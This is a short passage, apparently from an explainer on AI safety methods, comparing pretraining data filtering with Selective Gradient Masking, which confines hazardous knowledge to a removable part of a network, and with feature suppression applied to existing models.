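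Filtering also requires a developer to decide what to remove before training begins, and to train a second model if approved researchers need the missing knowledge. Selective Gradient Masking, from December 2025, addresses the second problem. It is one of a group of methods that, as Maiwald and colleagues explain, confine hazardous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can delete that part from the public version and keep it in a version for trusted users. But the method must be used from the start of training, whereas developers can apply feature suppression to existing models.
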